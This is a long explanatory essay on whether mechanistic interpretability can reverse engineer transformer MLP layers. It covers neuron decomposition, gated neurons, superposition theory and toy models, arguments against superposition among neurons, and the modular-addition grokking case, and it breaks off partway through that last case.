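# Can mechanistic interpretability reverse engineer the MLP layers of realistic neural networks?

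## What an MLP layer computes and what it would mean to reverse engineer it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that no engineer chooses by hand. Researchers work backwards from these numbers towards steps a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They have succeeded with parts of some image classifiers and with a few very small language models. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers of larger language models, which hold most of the weights, have proved much harder.

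### From the residual stream to a single neuron

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it to the stream. The layers are arranged in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at "she" can pick up information from a name ten words earlier. The MLP layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

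Because every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the vector the token started with plus the sum of all earlier updates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, single out this property as the one that lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions. (A rescaling step before each layer complicates the algebra, and most descriptions leave it out.)

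The MLP layer itself is short to write down:

out = W_out f(W_in x)

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position. The matrix W_in maps x to a list of numbers that is often four times as long, with one number for each neuron. The function f then acts on each number separately, and W_out maps the result back to the length of x. A simple choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear f, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the layer could compute only linear functions.

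The same formula splits into a sum over neurons. Let r_i be the i-th row of W_in and w_i the i-th column of W_out. Then

out = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n, where a_i = f(r_i · x)

Each neuron has a read vector r_i, an activation a_i and a write vector w_i. The dot product r_i · x measures how far the stream points along the read vector, f turns the result into the activation, and the layer adds the write vector, scaled by a_i, to the stream. The neurons in a layer do not affect each other, so the layer's output is exactly the sum of their contributions. A model with a 768-entry stream typically has 3,072 neurons in each layer.

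A toy example shows what one neuron can do. Suppose the first entry of the stream, x, is 1 when the previous token is "New" and 0 otherwise, and the second entry, y, is 1 when the current token is "York" and 0 otherwise. The third entry is always 1, and the fourth starts at 0. If a neuron has the read vector (1, 1, −1, 0) and the write vector (0, 0, 0, 2), its activation is ReLU(x + y − 1).

| x ("New" before) | y ("York" here) | x + y − 1 | Activation | Added to the fourth entry |
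|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron computes the logical AND of its two inputs and writes 2 into the fourth entry exactly when the text reads "New York". Later layers can use that entry. No linear map could compute AND, because for any function ax + by + c, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For AND, the two sums are 1 and 0.

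The label "AND" holds only because each input is either 0 or 1. If x could reach 2, the neuron would fire without any "York". With x at 0.7 and y at 0.6, it would fire at 0.3, and we would have to decide what that partial activation means about the presence of "New York".

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron, with two read vectors. The common version is SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. The activation becomes

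a_i = Swish(g_i · x) × (r_i · x)

where g_i is the gate vector. Swish is a smoothed ReLU: Swish(z) stays close to z when z is large and positive, stays close to zero when z is very negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. The layer still adds a_i w_i for each neuron, so the sum over neurons survives unchanged.

A gated neuron can add or subtract its write vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. For example, if the gate product g_i · x is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. If r_i · x is 2, the activation is then about 5.7. If r_i · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the write vector as strongly as it added it in the first case. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and examine them separately, because the text that drives a neuron strongly positive may have little in common with the text that drives it strongly negative.

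Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an idealised example of a neuron whose gate vector matches "a verb comes next", while its other read vector r_i and its write vector w_i both match the word "review". When a verb is likely, this neuron amplifies whatever evidence the residual stream already holds for or against "review". They point out that flipping the signs of r_i and w_i together doesn't change the layer's output, so which pole counts as positive is an accident of training. A researcher who collects only the passages with the highest activations sees only one pole.

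Unlike ReLU, Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs. At a gate product of −1, for example, it gives about −0.27, which weakly reverses the neuron's usual effect. Gerstner and Schütze found trained neurons for which treating Swish as ReLU is misleading.

### Features, circuits and neurons that mix meanings

"New York" in the toy case is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Researchers do not agree on a much more exact definition. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda calls the idea fuzzy and explains it with examples, such as the property that a text is Python code or that a token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower". Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A direction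 that tracked Python code but that no later layer used would not meet their definition. A crisp feature matches one concept that a person can state, and is clearly present or absent, as "New York" is in the table above.

A circuit is a set of features or neurons, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out a computation. The "New York" neuron and whatever part of an attention layer brought "New" from the previous position would form a small circuit.

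Neurons are the natural place to look for features because f acts on each one separately. This would no longer be true if we rewrote the middle list of the MLP in rotated coordinates. The residual stream has no such special axes, since layers only add to it and multiply it by matrices. If every feature had its own neuron, the main difficulty in interpreting an MLP layer would be the time needed to examine all its neurons.

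Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One neuron in layer 16 responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another to web styling and conversational prose.

A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as Nanda's glossary explains. For example, a layer could have two neurons and two features, where one feature activates the neurons in the ratio 2:1 and the other in the ratio 1:2. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and a change of coordinates separates the features perfectly.

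### Four standards of success

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. It defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some practical goal. This definition is broad, and in practice studies of MLP layers have four different aims.

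The least demanding kind of reverse engineering is to describe what makes a unit fire. A researcher collects the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and names what they share. This is easy to do, but people readily find themes in a handful of examples, including spurious ones, and the passages that activate a neuron most strongly may not be representative of the rest. Polysemantic neurons are especially hard to describe this way. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), the usual practice of giving each neuron a single description produces vague generalisations that miss the neuron's specific activation patterns.

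A stricter standard is whether the description lets someone predict where the neuron will fire. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a typical automated version of this test. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the top passages, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into active and silent. Half were active, so guessing would score 0.5; the neurons of the paper's main model averaged 0.866. GPT-4o-mini only had to judge whether a neuron fired, not how strongly, and weak firing had little effect on the score because the active passages were sampled with a weighting towards strong activations. A neuron can also score highly without having a single meaning. One of the Gemma neurons in *DUNE* scored 0.93 on an automated description test but responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

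Description and prediction both concern what a neuron responds to. To find out what its output does, researchers intervene on the network. In an ablation, they switch off part of the network, or fix its value, and see how the model's output degrades. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of components as the share of performance the model loses when that set is ablated, and its sufficiency as the share the model keeps when everything else is ablated. Suppose a model picks the right verb form 90% of the time when intact, 30% with a group of neurons ablated, and 72% with everything except that group ablated. The group's necessity for that task is 60/90, or about 0.67, and its sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8.

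Such numbers are rarely conclusive. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in its target behaviour. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job. A group of neurons that matters for verb forms may also do many other things on other text.

Accounting for the whole layer is the most ambitious standard. A common test replaces the layer's real output with the output the explanation predicts, and measures how much of the model's loss (its average prediction error) this recovers. If the loss is 3.0 with the layer intact, 5.0 with the layer ablated and 3.2 with the explanation in its place, the explanation recovers 90%. This figure depends heavily on how much damage the ablation does. If the ablation had raised the loss to 10, the same explanation would have scored 97%.

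Even full recovery would not show that a layer has been reverse engineered, since an exact copy of the layer achieves it without explaining anything. A readable substitute can recover a lot and still lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the network itself performs rather than another with similar outputs. Two procedures can give the same outputs on every test passage and still differ on a new one.

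Claims of success often meet one of these standards while readers judge them by another. A team can be right about what a thousand neurons respond to, and a critic who wants a full account can also be right that most of the layer's effect on the loss remains unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but less often that they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

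### The gap in the 2021 transformer work

The question about MLP layers took its present form in 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reverse engineered several toy transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. These models had at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention blocks with MLP blocks.

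Leaving out the MLPs made the mathematics tractable. When the positions each attention layer draws information from are held fixed, the rest of a model without MLPs is matrix multiplication, so the researchers could expand the product into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output scores. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, attention components that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They acknowledged that they also omitted MLP layers because they had had "much less success" with them.

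In a standard design, the omitted MLP layers hold two thirds of the combined MLP and attention weights. With d entries in the stream and 4d neurons, the two MLP matrices hold 8d² weights and the attention matrices hold 4d². Elhage and colleagues thought that less than the remaining third of a model could be understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

In "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the main obstacle to understanding MLP layers was a lack of neurons with a recognisable meaning. The algebra was a smaller obstacle. For a one-layer model with an MLP, it is possible to write down how much each token raises or lowers a neuron's input, either directly or through an attention head, and how the neuron's activation then changes the score of every possible next token. Deeper models are harder because one MLP layer feeds another.

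They had some reason to expect better results, because the function f should encourage features to line up with individual neurons, and an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, which should reduce the crowding. But they struggled even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a comment added in February 2023, Chris Olah, who led the project, called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

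There are three main explanations for why MLP neurons are hard to interpret. The first, which Olah's group suspected from the start, is superposition, meaning that an MLP layer represents many more features than it has neurons, so each neuron represents parts of several. The second is that small models have not learned clear-cut features, and larger models may be easier to interpret. The third is that the neurons were interpretable all along, but researchers studied them with poor tools.

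*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives some support to the legible-neurons account, though it takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit of analysis. It concedes the standard complaints about reading neurons directly: a neuron can mix meanings, lists of neurons came with no stated threshold, and readings did not carry over from one study to the next. It argues that researchers can fix much of this by treating the reading as a measurement, with a declared set of stimuli and a stated unit and resolution. Reading neurons directly also requires no second trained network between the researcher and the model.

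## Theory and toy models: how superposition would hide features

A list of 768 numbers can hold only 768 independent quantities, so a network that stores more features than that must make some errors. Superposition keeps these errors small because features are sparse. Most are absent from most text, so two overlapping features are seldom present at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to show the effect directly, and most later arguments for and against superposition start from its model.

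### The 2022 toy model

The model squeezes m features through a list of d numbers, with d smaller than m, and then tries to recover them. The data are synthetic. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. This means the researchers know the true features, which nobody does for a language model. The network is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

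Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The transpose Wᵀ reads every feature back by taking a dot product with its direction, b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU sets negative readouts to zero. Training minimises the average of

L = I_1(x_1 − x′_1)² + … + I_m(x_m − x′_m)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, as the data became sparser, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions, which affected the less important features first and gradually reached the most important ones.

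The overlapping directions formed regular shapes. At first, features came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so each had half a dimension. With sparser data, they also formed triangles (two thirds of a dimension per feature), pentagons (two fifths) and other arrangements of points spread evenly over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

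The compressed list h has no nonlinearity acting on its entries, so it is more like the residual stream than a layer of MLP neurons. The main experiments therefore show how a network could store features in superposition, but not how neurons could compute with them.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, which can be worked by hand, a single number h must represent two equally important features, each independently active with probability p = 1 − S.

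One option is to use h to represent the first feature and always guess the second feature's average value, p/2. The expected loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the features with opposite signs, so that h = x_1 − x_2, and to read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This recovers both values exactly when at most one feature is active. For example, if x_1 is 0 and x_2 is 0.6, h is −0.6 and the readouts are 0 and 0.6. When both features are active, each readout is off by the smaller of the two values. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, h is 0.2, the readouts are 0.2 and 0, and both are off by 0.6. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss summed over the two readouts is p²/3.

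| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is the better strategy when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, that threshold drops to 16%. The trained networks switched abruptly from one strategy to the other, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics.

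The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a value of 0.8 for the first feature would produce a reading of −0.8 for the second, so the network would make an error whenever either feature was active. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

### How much noise superposition causes

With hundreds of dimensions, features no longer need to come in pairs, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A short calculation shows how close to perpendicular they are.

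The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.036 for d = 768, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If we choose coordinates so that the first vector lies along an axis, the dot product is one entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

Now suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and we read out a feature that is absent. The reading should be zero. It is actually the sum of k small dot products with random signs. Their variances add up to k/d, so the typical noise is

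√(k/d)

With 768 dimensions and 10 active features, this comes to 0.11. With 30 active features it is 0.20, and with 100 it is 0.36.

The total number of features does not appear in the formula, but it affects the number of false alarms. Suppose a network stores 16,000 features and counts one as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 10 active features, noise pushes some absent feature above this threshold in about one input in ten. With 30 active features, about 90 absent features exceed it on every input, three times the number actually present. For random directions, false alarms become rare when d is larger than roughly 8k ln m. The number of stored features can therefore grow exponentially with d, as long as few are active at once.

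*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that about k² log m dimensions are enough for accurate linear readouts of m features when at most k are active at once, and that the true requirement cannot be much lower. The k is squared because some sets of active features overlap in ways that all shift a readout in the same direction. Even under these bounds, a layer can store exponentially many features. *How much superposition is there* concludes that 16,000 features in 768 dimensions give plenty of overlap for a realistic test.

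### Computing with features in superposition

Storing features this way would already make the residual stream hard to read. An MLP layer also has to compute new features from old ones. The obvious design uses one neuron for each new feature, like the "New York" neuron in the previous section. Superposition is a more serious problem for reading neurons if n neurons can compute many more than n new features.

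Elhage and colleagues found an early sign that neural networks can compute in superposition. They trained toy networks to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this normally takes two neurons per input, but the networks learned to do it in superposition, with fewer than two neurons per input.

The standard test problem since then has been to compute the AND of every pair among m features that are each on or off. With 2,000 features, there are almost two million pairs. One solution connects each feature to a random subset of the neurons and gives every neuron the activation ReLU(sum of its inputs − 1). Suppose there are 1,000 neurons and each feature connects to 100 of them. Any two features, A and B, then share about ten neurons. If A and B are on and all other features are off, the shared neurons each output 1. If only A is on, they all output 0. The average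 over these neurons is therefore the AND of A and B, and every other pair is computed the same way by a different set of about ten neurons.

The scheme stops working when too many features are active. If A is on, B is off and one unrelated feature is on, that feature activates about one of the ten shared neurons, and the average rises from 0 to 0.1. With five unrelated features on, the average rises to 0.5 and no longer shows whether B is on.

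In refined versions of this construction, the number of neurons needed grows only as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. With extra layers that clean up errors, a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. These formulas give growth rates without the constants, so we can't use them to calculate how many ANDs a real layer with 3,072 neurons could compute.

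In a layer built this way, each neuron would respond to hundreds of unrelated features, and only the pattern across a set of neurons would represent "A and B". A researcher who read the passages that most activate one neuron would find no common theme, and collecting more passages would not help.

### What trained toy networks learn

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a small network did learn the all-pairs task. The construction uses a few neurons for each pair, but in the trained network every neuron was useful for every output. A tool designed to find the small groups of neurons in the construction would have missed the trained network's solution.

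*Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task, distinguishes two difficulties that are often both called "superposition". A network's inputs may already be in superposition, and the network may have too few neurons for the functions it needs to compute. The paper uses "computation in superposition" only for the first difficulty and calls the second "compressed computation". The second is the greater worry for interpreting MLP neurons.

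Another toy model seemed to overcome that shortage by computing 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than a network could reach by computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to an accident in the set-up. A noisy residual stream had mixed the inputs, which in effect added a mixing matrix to the network's training targets. The advantage grew with the size of that matrix and vanished without it. The error is sobering because the model was tiny and researchers had designed its task.

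Toy models show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse and there are more of them than the model has dimensions. But researchers choose how many features a toy model has and how often each appears, so the results can't show that language has this structure. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

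Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can arise in several other ways.

The features may not line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of two neurons that each respond to the same two features. This misalignment can help the layer compute. For example, an MLP layer cannot multiply x and y directly, but xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a few ReLU neurons can approximate each square. These neurons respond to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would call them polysemantic, although the layer represents only two quantities and does not compress them.

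A neuron can also contribute the same thing to the output for inputs that have little in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

Some features may not be directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the model's activations. If a vector's direction always stood for one feature and its length for that feature's intensity, changing the length should not have changed the task. Hewitt optimised the vector for this purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often models encode features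 this way on ordinary text.

At the extreme, a network might memorise data with an arbitrary code. Ten neurons that are each on or off can label 1,024 items, and each neuron would fire on half of them, with no pattern a person could describe. Pure codes of this kind often need unrealistically precise weights, so training probably produces few of them.

These possibilities call for different tools. A change of coordinates is enough in the two-neuron example, but it cannot separate features in superposition, so researchers must look for a larger set of overlapping directions. Even well-known examples can be misread. Cammarata helped publish a car circuit in an image model as the original example of superposition, but he now rejects that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

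### Linsefors's case against superposition among neurons

In late November, Linsefors (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition depends on the part of the network, whereas most discussions treat it as something a network either has or lacks. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not among its MLP neurons. Her claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. She gives four reasons.

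The first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In the interference estimate for 30 active features and a 768-entry stream, the noise was 0.20 and produced about 90 false alarms. If those 30 features also overlapped at random among 3,072 neurons, they would add noise of about 0.10. The combined noise would be only 0.22, but false alarms would double to about 190, because they depend on the tail of the noise distribution. Noise then builds up from layer to layer unless something removes it.

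*Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrects an earlier proposal for packing many small circuits into one network. The errors in the earlier design grew too large over several layers. In the corrected design, the main source of error is leakage from active circuits into circuits that should be idle, and each circuit can use only a small share of the neurons. This supports Linsefors's concern about noise. But the corrected design does compute in superposition over several layers, so noise limits this kind of computation without ruling it out.

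Data from real models do not settle the matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 models, this share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. Superposition could produce similar figures, although they look too dense for a scheme that depends on sparse activity. For example, 30 active features spread over 30 neurons each would occupy up to 900 of 3,072 neurons, or 29%.

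Linsefors's next reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than an MLP layer does. A 12-layer model with a 768-entry stream and 3,072 neurons per layer has 36,864 neurons in total, or 48 for every entry of the stream. Even if each neuron computed exactly one feature, the stream could not give every feature its own dimension. A single MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and it holds only its own results. This is a convincing reason to expect superposition in the stream, but it is weaker evidence about the neurons, because a layer could still have fewer neurons than features.

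She also thinks that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Averaging several copies of a signal reduces independent noise, but halving the noise takes four copies. *Rotations in superposition*, a follow-up toy model, spreads the signal that switches a circuit on over several neurons for this reason. Spreading it much further would make some pairs of circuits share more than one neuron, and the model's error calculation assumes that none do. However, an ordinary MLP layer already removes some noise without extra copies, because a neuron with a negative bias outputs exactly zero when its input contains only weak noise. How much this helps depends on how far real features stand above the noise, which is an empirical question.

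Her last reason comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study she co-authored with Bushnaq, Braun and others. Their method for splitting up a model's weights left fewer live components in the MLPs than there were neurons. This is the only one of the four reasons based on a trained language model, and it depends on how completely the method finds the components.

### How a model can store more facts than it has neurons

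Linsefors herself raises the objection that language models store far more facts than they have neurons. If each fact needs its own feature in an MLP layer, superposition among the neurons is unavoidable.

But a fact does not need its own feature. Suppose the stream holds a direction for each of 1,000 people, and one neuron's read vector is the sum of the directions for the 30 who play basketball. The neuron should fire only for those 30. The interference estimate implies that it misclassifies about 0.6% of people with 768 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, and training could find a better read vector than a plain sum. This one neuron stores 1,000 yes-or-no facts and has a single meaning, "this person plays basketball".

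The number of weights ultimately limits how many facts an MLP layer can store. Picking one answer out of F possibilities takes log₂ F bits, so F facts need about F log₂ F bits of storage. A layer with 768 stream entries and 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million MLP weights. If each weight stored one usable bit, the layer could hold about 262,000 facts, or 85 per neuron. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that MLPs can achieve this scaling. Its construction sets the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly, without training, and the number of weights grows in proportion to F log F.

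Facts about combinations of features are harder. Suppose a neuron has to recognise Michael Jordan, Larry Bird and Magic Johnson from separate first-name and last-name features. If it adds up these six features and subtracts a threshold, it will also accept "Larry Jordan" and five other wrong combinations. To avoid this, a network can use several neurons that group the names differently and check that they agree, which is close to the all-pairs scheme described above. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* studied a similar task, in which a network must recognise valid pairs of first and last names. It presented a hand-built network that solved the task by computing in superposition, and found that a trained network partly used the same mechanism.

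Large models may have an easier way to do this. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could answer a question about Jordan's sport using interpretable neurons for athletes, American celebrities and basketball.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a feature. A layer that stores 262,000 facts like "Michael Jordan plays basketball" has far more features than neurons if each fact counts as a feature, but it may have no superposition among its neurons if only properties like "plays basketball" count. Linsefors does not think the concept of superposition is very useful in practice.

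### Attempts to measure superposition in real models

The best evidence so far concerns the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer with a 256-entry stream. The paper replaces the model's MLP with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the layer using more readable features, and calculates how strongly each token, position and feature acts on every other part of the model through the stream. This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

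Many of those connections exist only because the stream is narrow. For example, the token "IN" strongly promotes "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. A connection's size was a poor guide to whether it mattered, because helpful and harmful connections appeared at every size. So even if Linsefors is right and every neuron has a clear meaning, the connections between layers may be hard to interpret.

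*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examines how superposition affects loss as models get wider. Two random directions in a d-dimensional stream have a typical squared overlap of 1/d, so if overlap in the stream causes much of a model's error, loss should fall roughly in proportion to 1/d as the stream widens. The paper reports this pattern in toy models with strong superposition, and its analysis of large language models suggests that they are also in strong superposition. But wider models usually also have more neurons and weights, so the trend alone cannot show which of these changes reduces the loss.

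Measuring superposition among neurons is harder because it requires counting features that no one can list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of features from a large learned set. This measurement depends on the autoencoder having found the features the network actually uses.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. If each feature were spread over many neurons, a good autoencoder should need far fewer units than a description in neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Such mixtures should be common in the all-pairs scheme,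 where each neuron serves thousands of unrelated pairs.

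## Small transformers whose MLP has been fully explained

Researchers can avoid guessing at a network's features by training it on a task whose solution they can write down. They have studied modular addition most, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer had learned for this task. They left part of the MLP layer unexplained, and later researchers explained most of that part.

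### Turning numbers into angles

The transformer had to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input was three tokens, "a b =", and its output was a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It had one attention layer with four heads, a 128-entry residual stream and an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. There are 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It soon memorised these examples but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

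The learned algorithm represents each number as an angle. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. As a runs from 0 to 113, the angle wa goes round the circle exactly k times and returns to its starting point, so the wrapping happens automatically. The network stores a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. To add the numbers it must add the angles, which takes products of these values:

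cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute these two quantities. The output weights then score each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store as weights, so this last step is linear.

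For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 becomes 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives a sine of 0.88 + 0.10, or about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is two units round the circle.

| Candidate answer | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 2 | Total |
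|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the correct answer leads by only 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the correct answer. This constructive interference matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, for example, frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

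### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were significant in the weights that embed the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of them. They then multiplied the neurons' write vectors by the output matrix to see how each neuron affects each answer's score. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced these effects with an error below 0.55%. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity.

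For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Interventions on the network then tested whether these descriptions were enough.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
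| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace all scores with a sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Keeping only those directions, or only the five cosines, recovers all of its performance and even lowers the loss, apparently because this removes noise. But these losses are so close to zero that a fairly rough approximation would also get every answer right. The five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and this account leaves the other 5% unexplained.

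The account did help Nanda and colleagues see that the network learned the algorithm gradually, which the accuracy curve didn't show because memorised answers still dominated the output. When they took earlier versions of the network and kept only the five frequencies that the final version uses, the loss on unseen sums began to fall well before the full network improved.

### How the neurons compute an integral

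This analysis located the required products in the MLP's activations without explaining how ReLU neurons had produced them. Some of the multiplication happened earlier, in two of the four attention heads, because a head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that can depend on the input. The formulas for the neurons were fitted to their activations, so they don't explain why a sum of ReLUs should give a clean cosine.

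Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a simpler transformer that adds modulo 59. Its attention layer always gives a and b a weight of one half, so only the MLP layer can do nonlinear work. The average of the two inputs is

½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the sines give the same expression with sin(w(a + b)/2) at the end. The average therefore points at half the required angle, and the MLP layer has to double it.

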